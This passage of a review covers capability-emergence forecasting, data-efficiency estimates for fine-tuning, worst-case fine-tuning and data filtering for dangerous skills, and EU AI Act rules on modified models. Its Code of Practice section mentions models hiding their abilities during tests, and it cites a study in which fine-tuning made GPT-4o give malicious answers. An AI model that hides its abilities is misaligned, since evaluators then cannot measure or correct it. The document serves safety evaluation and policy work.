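B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the skill starts to appear, and A is how fast the score rises after that. With D fine-tuning examples,

E = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fitted k, α and C to many fine-tuning runs, then set D, the number of examples, to the handful in an ordinary prompt. Suppose the skill appears at a loss of 2.10 after training on 1,000 examples and at 2.00 after training on 100. If α is 1, each tenfold cut in examples lowers the loss at which the skill appears by 0.10, so with five examples in a prompt, it should appear at about 1.87.

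They fitted the formula to pretraining checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked its predictions against the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss on all four benchmarks. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, it worked with models that had used 4.3 times less compute than the first model with the skill. The figure was 3.9 for the school mathematics of GSM8K, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for common-sense questions. The mathematics figure slightly overstates how early forecasts work, because one forecast between two successful ones failed.

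If a developer's next model uses ten times as much compute, a method that reaches only four times ahead can't reliably forecast whether that model will have the skill. Snell and colleagues note that forecasts have reached 1,000 times ahead for skills that have already begun to appear. They also tried a harder programming benchmark, APPS, on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but no Llama 2 model of that size exists to check this. Tasks that combine many skills, such as those agents do, may be even harder to forecast.

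The fine-tuning runs may be more useful to evaluators than the forecasts. They show that a model can score at chance when prompted and clearly above chance after a few hundred examples, so a score at chance gives little reassurance about what someone who can fine-tune the model could get it to do. The researchers leave open whether those examples bring out a latent skill or help build a new one.

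### How many examples will a task need?

If fine-tuning on 100 examples fails to unlock a skill, 1,000 might still work. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. Accuracy jumped after 50 examples on some tasks but barely moved on others until the model had trained on many more. These differences could not be predicted from the score before training, since tasks with similar starting scores could need very different amounts of data.

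Their method uses just 32 labeled examples to estimate how much training data a task needs. They pick these from the questions on which the model is least confident and calculate how training on each would change the parameters. If the changes point in similar directions, learning one example helps with the others, and the task should need little data. Chen and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning, the problems that models failed to learn produced parameter changes in different directions from those of other problems.

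The result, from 0 to 1, is the average share of the possible improvement across all training sizes, with size measured on a logarithmic scale. A value of 0.5 implies that about 70 examples bring half of the improvement, while 0.3 implies about 560. The estimates were off by 0.086 on average, compared with 0.124 for the next best measure the researchers tried. On ten more tasks, including some with written answers, the error was 0.109.

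Following the estimate saves some labelling. To reach 70% of the possible improvement, a developer who follows it labels about 219 more examples than necessary, while one who labels all 5,000 at the start labels 3,860 more than necessary. The saving shrinks as the target rises. At 95%, the excess is 1,115 examples with the estimate and 1,699 without it.

The method has a serious gap as a safety tool because it assumes that the model can reach its best score, usually human level, within 5,000 examples. It therefore estimates how quickly a model will learn a task, not whether it can. On MMLU and a set of medical entrance questions, the model stayed below about 75% of human level even after 10,000 examples, and the estimates got worse. Researchers also have to calibrate the method for each model on tasks whose data needs they already know, and there may be few suitable tasks for a dangerous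 skill. A low estimate also doesn't show that the model already has the skill. Showing that would require something like excess description length, which measures what the model absorbs.

### When the knowledge is missing

Testing the worst that fine-tuning can do is more reassuring when a model lacks a skill than when it has a hidden one. In 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both areas. This is fairly strong evidence about the methods of the time, because OpenAI had more expertise and computing power than most attackers. But the test couldn't cover later methods, which people could apply to the model because its parameters are public.

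Developers can also try to ensure that a skill is absent by removing the relevant text from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) did this for text related to biological threats. Their models, with about 7 billion parameters, resisted later fine-tuning on such text far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. However, the models could still use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

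It is less clear how long this protection will last. The small models pretrained without astronomy, Rust or Chinese generally made up much of the gap from relatively little text. If stronger models need even less, filtering will become a smaller obstacle to acquiring dangerous skills as models improve. Evaluations should therefore test a filtered model with documents or a search tool, as well as after extra training.

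### A legal line at one third

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to document it and, if the model poses "systemic risk", test it and reduce the dangers. If somebody else modifies the model, the guidelines of the European Commission (2025) make that person its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The only indicator they give for this is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

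If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other. Oddly, this means that a modifier who knows a systemic-risk model was trained with 10²⁶ operations may use about 3.3 × 10²⁵, but one who doesn't may use only a tenth as much.

Almost none of the low-compute interventions in this literature come near the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. According to the guidelines, compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, so a third of the compute means training on about a third as much text. For a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, that is about 3.3 trillion. The reinforcement learning run that improved a Qwen model by training 13 parameters produced at most 369 million tokens,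 about 9,000 times fewer. The most compute-intensive enhancement in Davidson and colleagues' figures above, fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text, took about 10% of the original compute. Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples to make GPT-4o give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Adding a new scaffold uses no training compute.

The threshold is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's abilities or dangers have changed. A company could also cross it while doing something harmless, such as adding several languages. The European Commission has a practical reason for it, since a stricter threshold would impose a provider's duties on thousands of businesses that fine-tune models for ordinary work. The Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning falls below the threshold. According to the guidelines, few modifications currently exceed it, and the approach is forward-looking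 and open to change. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the 10²⁵ threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, though experts and governments had urged it to.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that, under a separate rule based on what a system is for, a person whose change makes a system high-risk may become its provider. This could apply to someone who uses a cheap adapter to turn a chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants. But Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the duties for such uses now start only in December 2027, and those for safety components in products in August 2028.

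### Who has to test for cheap modifications?

Below the one-third threshold, the original developer is mostly responsible for anticipating modifications. The guidelines justify the threshold partly on the grounds that a developer can't reasonably foresee how changes above it would alter the risk, which suggests that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Any further training the developer does itself, however small, also counts as part of the same model's lifecycle and is covered by its duties. For models without systemic risk, however, these rules don't require anyone to run such risk tests.

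For the others, the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) sets out what good testing involves. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, such as fine-tuning, and to reduce the risk that a model hides its abilities. They must at least match the elicitation skills of the relevant attackers and the tools and scaffolds that users are likely to have. They must also check whether their safeguards survive attempts to remove them by fine-tuning.

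This closely matches the effort premise. To support it, the code says evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough compute and engineering help to find bugs or refusals that lower the scores. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. People who download a model have years to work on it, so a test of that length can match an attacker only if the evaluators are much better equipped or leave a wide margin for error.

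The code is less specific about data and generalization. It calls for relevant training data and results that hold outside the test, but it doesn't specify how many demonstrations are enough or how far the training tasks should differ from the test tasks. An outline of a developer's safety framework on METR's website (2025), partly derived from the code, adds trigger points for lighter and fuller evaluations during development and deployment, and includes safety margins. Margins are a sensible response to imperfect elicitation, but choosing their size requires some estimate of how much the tests missed.

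Developers have varied in how much detail they publish about their testing practices. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared reports on models from eight developers with the code's requirements. The practices it lists include flexible limits on output length in tests of hacking skill and pass@5 results in tests related to weapons. Both give a model more chances to show a skill, but they don't measure what it could do after training on a few hundred examples.

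The code also lets developers skip outside evaluators for a model that seems no more dangerous than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on light benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. Je and Raffel's tasks and Snell and colleagues' checkpoints suggest that two models with equal scores can differ greatly in how much they would gain from a little training. The exemption would be safer if developers also had to compare the models after the same brief fine-tuning.
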